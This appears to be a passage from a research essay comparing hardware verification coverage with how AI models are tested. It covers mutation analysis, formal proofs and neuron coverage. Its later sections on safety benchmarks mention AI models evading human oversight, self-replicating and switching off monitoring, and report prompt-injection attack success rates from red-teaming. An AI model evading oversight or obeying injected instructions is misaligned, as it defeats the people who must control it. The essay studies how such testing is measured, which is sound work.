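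An incomplete coverage model is often a fair diagnosis of a particular bug, and Kantrowitz and Noack came to much the same conclusion about the Alpha's bypasses. But if people give this explanation for every escaped bug, no bug can count as evidence against coverage. They would be defending the claim that a complete coverage model leaves nothing out, which is true by definition.

A more useful claim is that few serious bugs remain once a team has closed a coverage model that competent reviewers approved before tape-out. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers to grade coverage models in advance, then counting the bugs that appear later. Finding as many bugs after closure of highly graded models as after closure of poorly graded ones would be evidence against the claim.

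The industry surveys don't test this. Siemens found that projects without significant bug escapes tended to use more verification techniques, but couldn't measure how well teams used them. If those projects had used fewer techniques instead, supporters of coverage could have said that the other teams used theirs poorly.

The experiments with bugs planted in processors don't settle the question either, because they relied mostly on coverage that tools derive from the RTL rather than coverage defined by a carefully written functional model.

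The Ibex plan shows why it matters to judge a coverage model before anyone knows about the bug. Its engineers explained in writing why they didn't need the combination that later mattered, and a competent reviewer could easily have agreed, so calling the plan poor because of one bug would be hindsight. A better coverage model might not have caught the Alpha's cache-timing error, because the team had already thought of the problem but its checker was broken.

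Even when practitioners are right to blame the coverage model for a missed bug, that explanation doesn't help a manager decide whether to tape out. A poor model can reach 100 percent coverage just as a good one can, so the manager can't tell from the score which kind the team used.

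## Can coverage be made to measure checking as well as stimulus?

A coverage hit records that a test reached something in the design. To find a bug, a test has to meet three conditions:

1. Activation: the test runs the faulty logic with values that make it compute something wrong.
2. Propagation: the wrong value reaches a signal that the testbench observes.
3. Detection: a checker compares that signal with the right answer and reports the difference.

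Suppose the designer of the 8-entry queue types `count + 2` instead of `count + 1`. The only output that depends on `count` is a signal called `full`, which turns on when `count` reaches 8. The first write activates the bug by setting `count` to 2 instead of 1, but `full` stays off, as it should, so nothing looks wrong from outside. The fourth write brings `count` to 8 and turns `full` on when the queue is only half full, so the error has propagated to an output. If the testbench checks the data words but ignores `full`, the test still passes.

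The faulty line counts as covered after the first write. Line coverage measures only part of activation, because a line can run with values for which the bug makes no difference. Assertion coverage goes further by recording that a check ran, but only for the behaviour the assertion describes. Kantrowitz and Noack treated coverage analysis and correctness checking as separate jobs on the Alpha. Other researchers were already trying to build part of correctness checking into the coverage figure.

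### Following an error to an output

In 1996, Devadas, Ghosh and Keutzer proposed observability-based coverage. As Vedantam explains, this metric counts a statement as covered only if it runs and a mistake in it could affect a visible output. In *OCCOM* (1998), Fallah, Devadas and Keutzer presented an efficient way to compute such a metric.

The method attaches a tag to the result of an assignment to represent a possible error of unknown size. The simulation continues with its ordinary values, and the tool works out where the tag would go. An adder passes the tag on, because a wrong input gives a wrong sum. An AND gate passes it on only if the other input is 1, because with a 0 the output is 0 either way. The assignment counts as covered if its tag reaches an output.

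This RTL keeps a running total and copies it to an output called `out` on request:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  if (reset)     total <= 0;
  else if (add)  total <= total + data;
  if (show)      out   <= total;
end
```

Suppose a test resets the circuit on the first tick, shows the total on the second, and adds 5 on the third. It executes all three assignments, so line coverage is 100 percent. The tags from the reset and the `show` line both reach `out` on the second tick. But the test ends before showing the new total, so the tag from the addition never leaves `total`. Observability-based coverage is therefore 2 out of 3, or 67 percent. Showing the total again on a fourth tick raises it to 100 percent.

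A tag doesn't record how large an error is, so the tool sometimes has to guess whether the error would affect the result. If the design compares `total` with 100 and `total` is 5, an error of 1 doesn't change the result but an error of 200 does. Jiang, Liu and Jou (2007), in *Observability Analysis on HDL Descriptions for Effective Functional Validation*, object that OCCOM classifies a tag only as observed or unobserved. An error that would show up at almost any size gets the same credit as one that would show up only if it were very large.

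*An Efficient Evaluation and Vector Generation Method for Observability-Enhanced Statement Coverage* reports that the computational overhead of the existing algorithms also made them hard to integrate into simulators.

Observability-based coverage also doesn't measure whether the testbench would detect an error. A tag that reaches `out` counts even if the testbench has no checker for `out`, or has one that doesn't work, like the cache-timing checker on the Alpha.

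### Planting errors to test the tests

A team can test a checker directly by giving it a known error. Vedantam did this for his three designs by driving each one correctly but telling the scoreboard to expect a corrupted value, such as one that had a flipped bit or was off by one. The scoreboards flagged all 14 errors. These tests take little effort and show that the scoreboards can detect a mismatch, but they cover only the third condition. Vedantam never changed the RTL, so he could not learn whether his tests would activate a real bug or carry its effects to the scoreboard.

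Mutation analysis tests all three conditions together. A tool makes many copies of the RTL, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original design fails on the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives. Vendors sell the technique to chip teams as "functional qualification" because it qualifies the testbench rather than the design.

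Here are four mutants of the running-total circuit. The checker compares `out` with the correct total every time the test asks to see it:

| Mutant | Three-tick test | Four-tick test |
|---|---|---|
| Reset sets `total` to 1 | Killed | Killed |
| The circuit subtracts `data` instead of adding it | Survives | Killed |
| `out` is always 0 | Survives | Killed |
| The circuit combines `total` and `data` with a bitwise OR instead of adding them | Survives | Survives |

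The three-tick test kills only one of the four mutants, although its line coverage is 100 percent. The four-tick test has full observability-based coverage but kills only three. The last mutant, which replaces + with OR, survives because 0 + 5 and 0 OR 5 are both 5. Adding 5 twice would expose it, because the correct total would be 10 and the mutant's would still be 5. Deleting the checker wouldn't change the line or observability scores, but every mutant would survive.

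A surviving mutant gives an engineer something specific to investigate. The tests may lack the right values, the error may never reach an output, or the checker may be missing or broken. A mutant that made the Alpha's cache accesses one cycle late would probably have survived and led the team to its faulty checker.

Some mutants survive because they aren't errors at all. If the queue turns on `full` when `count == 8`, a tool might change the condition to `count >= 8`. The count never exceeds 8 in a correct queue, so the two versions always behave in the same way. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out:

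mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

If 170 of 200 mutants are killed and 10 are equivalent, the score is 170/190, or 89 percent. If the team labels all 30 survivors as equivalent, the score rises to 100 percent. Reviewers need to examine these labels as carefully as coverage exclusions, because both can raise a score by removing items from the denominator. A formal tool can sometimes prove that a mutant is equivalent, just as it can prove a coverage item unreachable, but hard cases still need an engineer's judgement.

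Mutation analysis also takes a lot of computing time. Running 1,000 one-minute tests on each of 2,000 mutants would take almost four years on one computer, or about a day and a half on a thousand. Larger designs have more possible mutants and usually need more tests, so the running time can grow much faster than the design. A tool can save time by moving on as soon as a test kills a mutant, and by skipping tests that never execute the altered line. A team can also test a random sample of mutants, since 400 are enough to estimate the score to within about 5 percentage points. But the survivors in a sample reveal only some of the gaps in the testing.

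A mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also tend to catch real bugs. There is some evidence that mutants resemble real bugs. Encarsia found two main patterns in processor bugs, wrong signals and faulty conditions, and a mutation tool can imitate both with small edits. But mutants that look like real bugs aren't necessarily as hard to catch. A mutant that breaks every addition is much easier to kill than one that breaks a single case, so a tool that makes mostly crude mutants will produce misleadingly high scores. A tool that edits existing code also can't imitate bugs where the designer forgot to build a feature.

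### How much a testbench can let through

Language models now write large amounts of plausible but faulty RTL, which gives researchers another way to measure how much testbenches miss. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) built the 1,114 tasks in *NotSoTiny* from designs in Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many small designs together. For each task, they removed one module from a design and asked a model to rebuild it from the remaining code.

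The researchers first tested the new modules with the projects' own testbenches. Modules that were valid Verilog passed 95 to 97 percent of the time. They then used a formal tool to compare each module with the original. The tool feeds the same inputs to both, compares their outputs bit by bit, and combines the results into one signal that stays at 1 while the outputs match. A solver searches for any input that makes the signal 0. For circuits with memory, the tool extends the comparison over up to 30 clock cycles.

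The best model wrote valid code for 86.8 percent of the tasks, but only 23.4 percent of its attempts were provably equivalent to the original. The testbenches accepted nearly everything that compiled. Their median code coverage was about 67 percent, and the median project had one assertion. Only about 26 percent had both more than one assertion and at least 80 percent code coverage.

The gap probably overstates how many bugs the testbenches missed. The models had to infer what each module did from the surrounding design, so a new module might differ from the original only in situations that never arise in that design. A formal tool can also fail to prove that two equivalent circuits match. The number of assertions is a rough measure of checking, since a single assertion in a loop can check thousands of values. Most of the projects were also small and educational, and a commercial team would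 normally check far more. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to treat a pass from these testbenches as proof of correctness.

### What a proof adds

A successful proof covers every input the assumptions allow, so the team doesn't need to worry about whether its tests would have activated a bug that violates the property.

The Pentium 4 multiplication bug from the first section shows how much this can matter. Intel concentrated its formal work on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, because bugs in those areas had previously escaped into finished chips. The team wrote separate specifications for this logic and used a tool to compare the RTL with them. The bug affected 68-bit operands of the form

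a = X × 2^(i+15) + 2^i and b = Y × 2^(j+15) + 2^j, with i + j = 54,

where X and Y are any integers that fit. Multiplying them gives

a × b = 2^54 + 2^69 × (X + Y + XY × 2^15).

The lowest 69 bits of the product therefore contain a single 1, in position 54. A processor can't keep every bit of a product, so it rounds the result. The "sticky bit" records whether any bit below a certain position was 1. Bentley doesn't give the cause of the error, but the algebra suggests that the logic overlooked that 1. When rounding a positive result up, the processor would then treat an inexact answer as exact and return a value slightly too small.

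Random operands would almost certainly have missed the bug, since the odds of hitting it were about 1 in 5 × 10^20. Ordinary tests could have executed every line of the multiplier and set the sticky bit to both 0 and 1. They could also have carried a tag from the sticky bit to the result and killed a mutant that held the bit at 0. So line coverage, observability-based coverage and a modest mutation analysis could all have given full scores despite the bug. A mutant that ignored only one bit of the product would probably have survived, and might have led an engineer to test each bit separately, but only if the tool had generated that mutant.

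The proofs also found a bug in the adder, which reported a carry for one combination of operands when there was none. Bentley thinks either bug could easily have escaped testing of the finished chips too, leaving Intel facing a recall like the one over the Pentium division bug. Intel later reran the proofs on the first chip derived from the Pentium 4 and found another complex floating-point bug.

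Proofs become much harder as a design grows, so a tool may offer only a bounded proof, which covers a certain number of clock ticks after reset. Design & Reuse suggests counting a property proved this way as "conditionally covered". The number of ticks can matter. A queue with room for 64 words takes at least 64 ticks to fill if it accepts one word per tick, so a 30-tick proof can't show what happens when the queue is full.

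### Are the proved properties enough?

A team that has proved its properties still has a coverage problem. *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure* describes formal verification as checking a design against a desired behaviour. If the team's properties describe only part of that behaviour, proving them all can leave the rest unchecked.

The simplest measure is assertion coverage, which FVM's *Coverage metrics in formal verification* defines as the percentage of assertions that the tool has proved. It is of little help, because a team can score 100 percent by writing only one easy property and proving it. The FVM text nonetheless says a high value indicates that the properties are effectively checking the design.

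A better measure identifies which parts of the RTL the properties could be checking. A property's cone of influence is all the logic that can affect the signals it mentions, which a tool finds by tracing the connections backwards. For example, the earlier assertion about the 8-entry queue requires that a read from a full queue leaves seven words. Its cone includes all three lines that change `count` but not the memory that holds the data, so the assertion can't detect a queue that delivers the wrong words.

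But logic can be in the cone of influence without mattering to the proof. The proof core is the part of the design that the tool needed to prove the property. For this assertion, the tool needs the line that subtracts 1 and the conditions that select it. It doesn't need the line that updates the count when the queue gains a word, so it could still prove the property if the designer had mistakenly typed `count + 2` there. That line is in the cone of influence but outside the proof core, and the team needs another property to check it.

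The core can also overstate what the property checks. The line that subtracts 1 is in the core, but the assertion checks it only when the queue is full, so it would miss a bug that appeared only when the queue held three words. A stricter method is to alter the RTL and run the proof again, as mutation analysis does with tests. If the property still holds, it doesn't detect that change. OneSpin's *Precise measure of verification progress and coverage improvement* advertises a commercial "fault observation coverage" measure for formal verification, and argues that metrics based on activated code are inadequate as the only indicator of quality.

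### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods compare the design with someone's account of what it should do, so none can detect an error shared by the specification, the checker and the design.

Suppose the specification requires the queue to raise a warning "when it holds six words". The customer needs the warning to stay on until the queue has drained, but the designer and the verification engineer both read the sentence literally, and the designer writes `warning = (count == 6)`. The warning then turns off when a seventh word arrives, which is when the customer needs it most. Tests can still cover the line, carry its tag to an output and pass every check, and a formal tool can still prove that the warning is on exactly when the queue holds six words.

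The mistake could even raise the mutation score. If the tool changed `==` to `>=`, it would create the design that the customer wanted, but the tests would kill this mutant because it doesn't match the checker.

The NotSoTiny experiment has a similar weakness because it treats the original module as correct. If the original's light testbench had missed a bug, the comparison would fail a model that wrote a correct version and pass one that reproduced the bug.

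Teams can reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the checks, although both groups may still start from the same faulty sentence. Someone who reads the code has a better chance of questioning the requirement. Bentley reports that code inspection found 1,554 of the 7,855 bugs on the Pentium 4, or about 20 percent, but he doesn't say how many of the 1,554 came from a shared misunderstanding.

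### How many teams use these methods

Formal verification has become fairly common. Siemens' *Part 11* reports that 19 percent of chip projects used it in 2007 and 29 percent in 2010. In 2012, about 32 percent used either formal property checking, in which engineers write the properties, or automatic formal tools, which generate checks for common problems. The actual growth may have been larger, because some respondents to the first two surveys may have been thinking of a different technique that checks whether two versions of a design match.

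By 2022, 35 percent of projects used formal property checking and 32 percent used automatic formal tools, according to SemiWiki. These figures can't be added, since a project may use both. SemiWiki reports that use of both had grown quickly over the previous eight years, while Siemens found that adoption of simulation techniques had been flat for several surveys. Adoption of SystemVerilog's assertion language, which engineers can use in both simulation and formal proofs, was 72 percent.

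Siemens EDA's discussion of the 2026 survey lists assertions and formal verification among the methods that became more widely adopted over most of the past 20 years. Any newer percentages would need careful interpretation, because recruitment changed in 2024 and they may describe a different population. The main evidence that teams use mutation analysis and observability-based coverage is that vendors sell tools for them, which is much weaker evidence than a survey. Even the figures for formal verification are a poor guide to how much of a chip each team checks this way, since a project can count as a user after proving a few properties of one block.

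## What could be counted as coverage in an AI model?

Chip coverage works because engineers wrote the design and can read it. An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from weights, numbers that a training program adjusts over many examples. The hand-written code around them runs in much the same way for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code behind each of 15 networks, so line coverage reveals almost nothing about such a system.

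Researchers have tried counting other things, each with a rough counterpart in chip verification:

| What to count | Closest chip counterpart | Who writes the list |
|---|---|---|
| Activity inside the model | Toggle coverage | A tool, from the network's structure |
| Combinations of input conditions | Crosses in functional coverage | Engineers, from a description of where the system will work |
| Hazards and capabilities that tests address | The test plan behind functional coverage | Researchers, regulators and developers |

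### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier neurons, using the weights, and passes on a number of its own. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a test set T,

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons).

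(Their printed formula has "for all" inputs, but their text and results make clear that one is enough.)

In one example, a network of eight neurons sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If a picture of a face then activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 7/8, or 87.5 percent.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input scores 67 percent at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

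Some evidence suggests that neuron coverage measures how varied the inputs are. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46. An input that activates new neurons is therefore more likely to be a new kind of input.

The DeepXplore tool also used coverage as a target. It altered images step by step both to activate unused neurons and to make one of several similar networks disagree with the others. Disagreement served as the checker, since two networks that give different answers can't both be right. DeepXplore found thousands of errors this way. For example, one driving network correctly turned left for an image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

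Full neuron coverage was easy to reach. Starting from 35 images, DeepXplore got to 100 percent on each of three large image classifiers in about 45 seconds. But Pei and colleagues left some layers out of the count because certain neurons in them were very hard to activate. A chip team would treat this as an exclusion and ask for proof that no input could activate those neurons.

The coverage target also reduced the number of errors found. In three runs with the digit networks, DeepXplore found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the target, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade because the altered images were more varied, and many disagreements can have the same cause.

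### What the critics found

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues suspected that tools of this kind found errors because they were searching for them, and that coverage had little to do with it. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail, turned up throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. If that is right, a natural input can hit a bin that also contains failures, so the hit gives little reason to trust the rest of the bin.

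Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial images and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across each layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. Some of the networks classified pictures and others steered cars. The researchers then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three ways:

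| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network more often | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Looks more natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a more even mix of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first row is less damaging than it looks. A method that has to activate extra neurons has less freedom to fool the network, so we should expect some loss. The experiment also tested coverage as a goal for generating inputs, rather than as a way to judge a test set collected for another purpose. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim neuron coverage is useless. But a stopping rule turns coverage into a goal, so developers who adopted one would face the problem that this experiment measured.

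Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with high neuron coverage may still share the biases of the training set. If none of the training images for a driving network contained snow, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow, so tests without snow could still activate every neuron. Code coverage likewise cannot reveal a missing feature, because there is no code for it to measure.

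Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reviews six metrics, including one adapted from a strict form of condition coverage. A more recent metric, Neural Coverage (NLC), has no threshold. It measures how much each neuron's output varies and how much the outputs vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC isn't really a coverage metric. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests.

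NLC handles this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 run first, the final score is 62.5, and if they run last it is 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can express it as a percentage or use it to decide that testing is complete. Chip coverage avoids all three problems because it counts how many bins on a fixed list have been hit, and a bin stays hit once a test hits it.

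### Neuron coverage in language models

Most of this work was on image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues applied seven coverage metrics to language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). For classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of the set, one with small changes that left the model's answers the same and one with small changes that made them wrong. For example, a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing still gave the right answer when "How" became "Htow", but changed its answer when "medicine" became "medicwne".

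If coverage is sensitive to errors, the copy with harmful changes should add clearly more coverage than the copy with harmless ones. On average it added only about 0.3 percentage points more. One of the metrics counts neurons whose outputs fall outside the range seen in training. For models of the same general type as today's chatbots, the harmless changes raised this metric by 21.6 points and the harmful ones by 22.1. For another type of model, the harmless changes raised it more. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help find failures.

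The scores depended much more on the settings. On the same 5,000 inputs, Llama-2, a 2023 model, had neuron coverage of 97 percent at a threshold of 0.25, 60 percent at 0.5 and 37 percent at 0.75. BERT, an older model, reached 100 percent at the lowest threshold before Ren and colleagues added any altered inputs. NLC fell when they added erroneous inputs, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' argument.

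The metrics were better at detecting variety. Coverage was higher when inputs were more spread out in 26 of 33 configurations, and when categories were better balanced in 30 of 33. A team could therefore use neuron coverage to notice that its test set is repetitive.

These results may not carry over to current models. The newest model tested was Llama-2, and the tasks involved short texts, whereas today's models can use tools and work on a task for hours. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's output over all the words in an input, so a neuron that responded strongly to a single word could have looked inactive. Counting a different internal unit might work better, since neurons don't always correspond to anything a person would recognise. But the study gives little support for using counts of active neurons to predict a language model's failures.

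Internal coverage metrics, which depend on a network's structure, can also take a lot of work to use when developers keep retraining the network, as Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. After retraining, a given neuron may respond to something else, so old hits no longer mean anything. Byun and colleagues recommend using these metrics together with others that don't depend on the network.

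### Combinations of inputs

A list of input conditions can still be used after a model is retrained, although the team has to run the tests again. Suppose engineers describe the inputs to a camera system with ten factors, such as weather, time of day and road surface, and give each factor four possible values. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations of all ten factors, which is too many to test thoroughly.

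Combinatorial testing has a smaller goal. Two-way, or pairwise, coverage requires every pair of values from different factors to appear together in at least one test. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 45 × 16 = 720 bins. Each test covers 45 bins, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are needed. A good generator can cover all the bins with a few dozen.

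The method assumes that most failures depend on only a few conditions. Pairwise coverage wouldn't reliably catch a failure that needs three, like the bypass bug in the Alpha processor. Ten factors form 120 groups of three with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 bins. A suite of 30 tests can cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of these, so it would miss more than half even if it covered every pair.

Grouping inputs is also riskier with a learned system. An engineer who puts queue levels 1 to 7 into a single bin can read the RTL to see whether the design treats them alike, but nobody can check a network this way to see whether it treats all overcast images alike. The two images that made the driving network steer in opposite directions differed only in brightness, so they could easily have been in the same bin.

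Some researchers have let software write the list instead. In Kim and colleagues' method, input domain coverage, a second neural network compresses each input into a few numbers, and a tool counts combinations of those numbers. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults, which is better evidence than neuron coverage has. But the numbers don't have names like "rain" or "night", so an engineer may struggle to work out what kind of input would fill a coverage hole.

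The same idea can be applied inside a network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCT, which looks for inputs that activate combinations of neurons. The number of combinations grows very quickly. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and covering the four on-off combinations of each pair would require more than 33 million bins. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their experiments because it takes too much computing.

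### Driving scenarios

Automated driving's version of input coverage came directly from chip verification. Yoav Hollander, a co-inventor on Verisity's coverage patent, later co-founded Foretellix, which sells tools for testing automated vehicles. Foretellix developed a language in which engineers describe a traffic situation, constrain its details and state which values to count. The automotive standards body ASAM based its OpenSCENARIO 2.0 standard partly on that language.

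Suppose engineers want to test how a car reacts when another vehicle cuts in front of it. They might divide the gap between the vehicles into five ranges, the car's speed into six and the difference in speed into four. The other vehicle can come from the left or the right, and the road can be wet or dry. Crossing these variables gives 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 480 bins. A generator picks exact values, a simulator runs the scene, and checkers detect collisions or dangerously short distances.

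The tool should fill the bins from what happened in the simulation, because the car's behaviour affects the result. If the generator specifies a gap of 10 metres but the car brakes early, the actual gap may be 20 metres, and the 10-metre bin should stay empty.

Driving is easier to enumerate than language, partly because speeds and distances have units and physical limits, so engineers can divide them into ranges without much argument. A collision is also much easier for a checker to recognise than a misleading answer. And developers can restrict the conditions in which the system operates (its operational design domain). If a system works only on dry motorways in daylight, its developers have a good reason to exclude snow from coverage, as long as the car reliably hands over control or stops when snow begins.

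A language model has no comparable boundary. A developer can prohibit certain uses, but users can still type whatever they like. Engineers can describe most traffic situations with a few dozen variables, whereas nobody has a similar list for everything people might ask a language model to do. The lack of such a list matters more than the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, but most are nonsense, and a camera can produce even more different images.

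Even in driving, the list can omit an important combination. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer it failed to recognise. The reported reasons were the trailer's white colour against a bright sky and its high ride height. As with the Alpha bypass, a team could have filled a separate bin for each condition without testing the two together.

### Lists of hazards and capabilities

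Language-model developers usually organise their tests by what could go wrong or what the model might be able to do. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) counts dozens of risk taxonomies, written by governments, companies and academics for different purposes. The largest recent effort, the MIT AI Risk Repository, combines many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies each risk by its cause and the area of society it affects, but doesn't explain how to measure any of them. AIR-Bench turns a taxonomy based on regulations and company policies into tests, though these apply only to the model, not to the product or setting around it.

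Researchers can use such a list as a coverage model and measure how much of it existing tests address. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this with the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which sets out commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or evading human oversight, and 9 tendencies, such as hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact) or showing bias. Prandi and colleagues had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into these 22 categories. They validated the method against 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

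On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6 percent of their relevant questions to hallucination and 31.2 percent to unreliable performance. No question addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A chip verification tool would count each category as one bin, regardless of how many questions it had. With at least three of the 22 bins empty, the score could be no higher than 19/22, or 86 percent. The score could therefore look respectable even though the benchmarks missed three capabilities that Prandi and colleagues consider central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

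The study's results depend on its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, and five of the six benchmarks they used were already common in developers' reports. They found that some developers used SecureBio and the software-engineering test SWE-Bench, neither of which is among the six. So the zeros apply only to these six benchmarks and don't show that nobody tests for these capabilities.

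The way the language model sorted the questions may also matter. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, which tests for social bias, supplied 58,492 of the questions, or 30 percent. Yet hallucination and unreliability together account for almost 93 percent of the average. Either the model put many of BBQ's questions under other headings, or it gave some questions more than one label. Chip simulation wouldn't require such a judgement, because each bin's definition specifies what counts as a hit.

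Other reviews also find uneven coverage. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) compares benchmarks across eight families of risk and finds that most concentrate on toxicity and bias. Few address deepfakes or system failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. It sorts their risks into ten categories, classifies benchmarks by how they measure safety, and reports that model rankings are unstable across benchmarks. If two tests of the same hazard rank models differently, a developer learns little from seeing that hazard marked as covered.

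This is a reason to want overlapping tests, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends for evaluation suites. Overlap doesn't raise merged chip coverage, but with AI models a second test of the same hazard can show that the first one was misleading.

### What does a hit mean?

In Prandi and colleagues' study, a category counts as addressed if somebody has written a question about it. This is a much weaker standard than in chip verification, where the simulator has to produce the situation. For example, a multiple-choice question about viruses may fall under biological threats, but the answer won't show whether the model could guide someone through making a weapon. A stricter definition would require the model to attempt a realistic task.

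Another problem is that language models usually generate text partly at random, whereas a chip simulation normally gives the same result when an engineer repeats it with the same random seed and design. The same prompt may therefore fill a bin for a behaviour, such as an attempt to switch off monitoring, on one run and not on the next. Bins for inputs, such as a request in Swahili, avoid this problem because they are hit whatever the model answers.

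If a prompt triggers a behaviour 2 percent of the time, 50 runs have a 36 percent chance of all missing it. If one run does show it, a merged coverage report will mark the bin as hit without showing how often the behaviour occurs. Kim and colleagues note that flaky tests, which give different results on different runs, can make ordinary software coverage depend on test order, and they blame the tests. With a language model, the variation is part of the product, so developers can't remove it by fixing the tests. They would have to record a rate for each bin instead of a hit.

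A hit is also weak evidence about similar inputs. In Ren and colleagues' example, changing one letter of "medicine" reversed the model's answer. A developer who crossed 10 hazards with 20 languages, 15 tools and 5 styles of request would have 15,000 bins, each of which could contain an enormous number of differently worded requests. Pairwise coverage would reduce the total to 875 bins, but the untested wordings would be no safer to ignore.

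Finally, every list depends on what its writers already know. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analyses 210 safety benchmarks and sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. It recommends extending tests beyond well-understood risks, using more open-ended methods to look for new ones, and stating each benchmark's blind spots in advance. For a test of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, one stated blind spot might be manipulation spread over several messages. A developer could then record that gap as an exclusion and would have to justify accepting it.

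## Could an AI evaluation suite tell its developer when to stop?

An AI developer faces much the same decision as a chip team before tape-out. It can always run more tests on a new model, but every extra week delays the product. To use an evaluation suite as a stopping rule, the developer would have to know when an evaluation is complete. People often mistake a high score or a saturated benchmark for a complete evaluation.

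### High scores, saturated benchmarks and finished evaluations

Coverage closure corresponds to a finished evaluation, not to a high score or a saturated benchmark. An evaluation is finished when the developer has tested everything on a list agreed in advance, found the results acceptable and justified every exclusion. A high score means that the model did well on the tasks in a test, however few there were. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

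OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released on 3 September, covers hazards including indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI system that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI also retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

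Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks and found a higher success rate than OpenAI's test did. When an attacker had 15 attempts at a scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time. The extra attempts explain much of the difference. But if the attempts are independent, that result implies a success rate of at least 0.6 percent per attempt, almost three times the 0.21 percent in OpenAI's test. A developer who stopped because the first test was nearly saturated would have underestimated the risk.

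Saturation causes a different problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a saturated test can show that a model has crossed a threshold but not by how much. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory skills to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of them, and OpenAI suspects that two have become saturated.

### How developers end testing now

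In their policies, developers mostly describe when they will test and what they will do if a test finds something dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting if safeguards were too weak.

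The usual trigger is a capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it first thought Astra might reach this level, then ran more evaluations and concluded that the model did. A positive finding like this can end the testing, because more tests are unlikely to reverse it.

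Knowing when to stop is much harder after a negative finding. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or different tools could bring out abilities that its tests missed. If a model stays below a threshold, someone still has to decide how much effort the testers should have put into finding those abilities.

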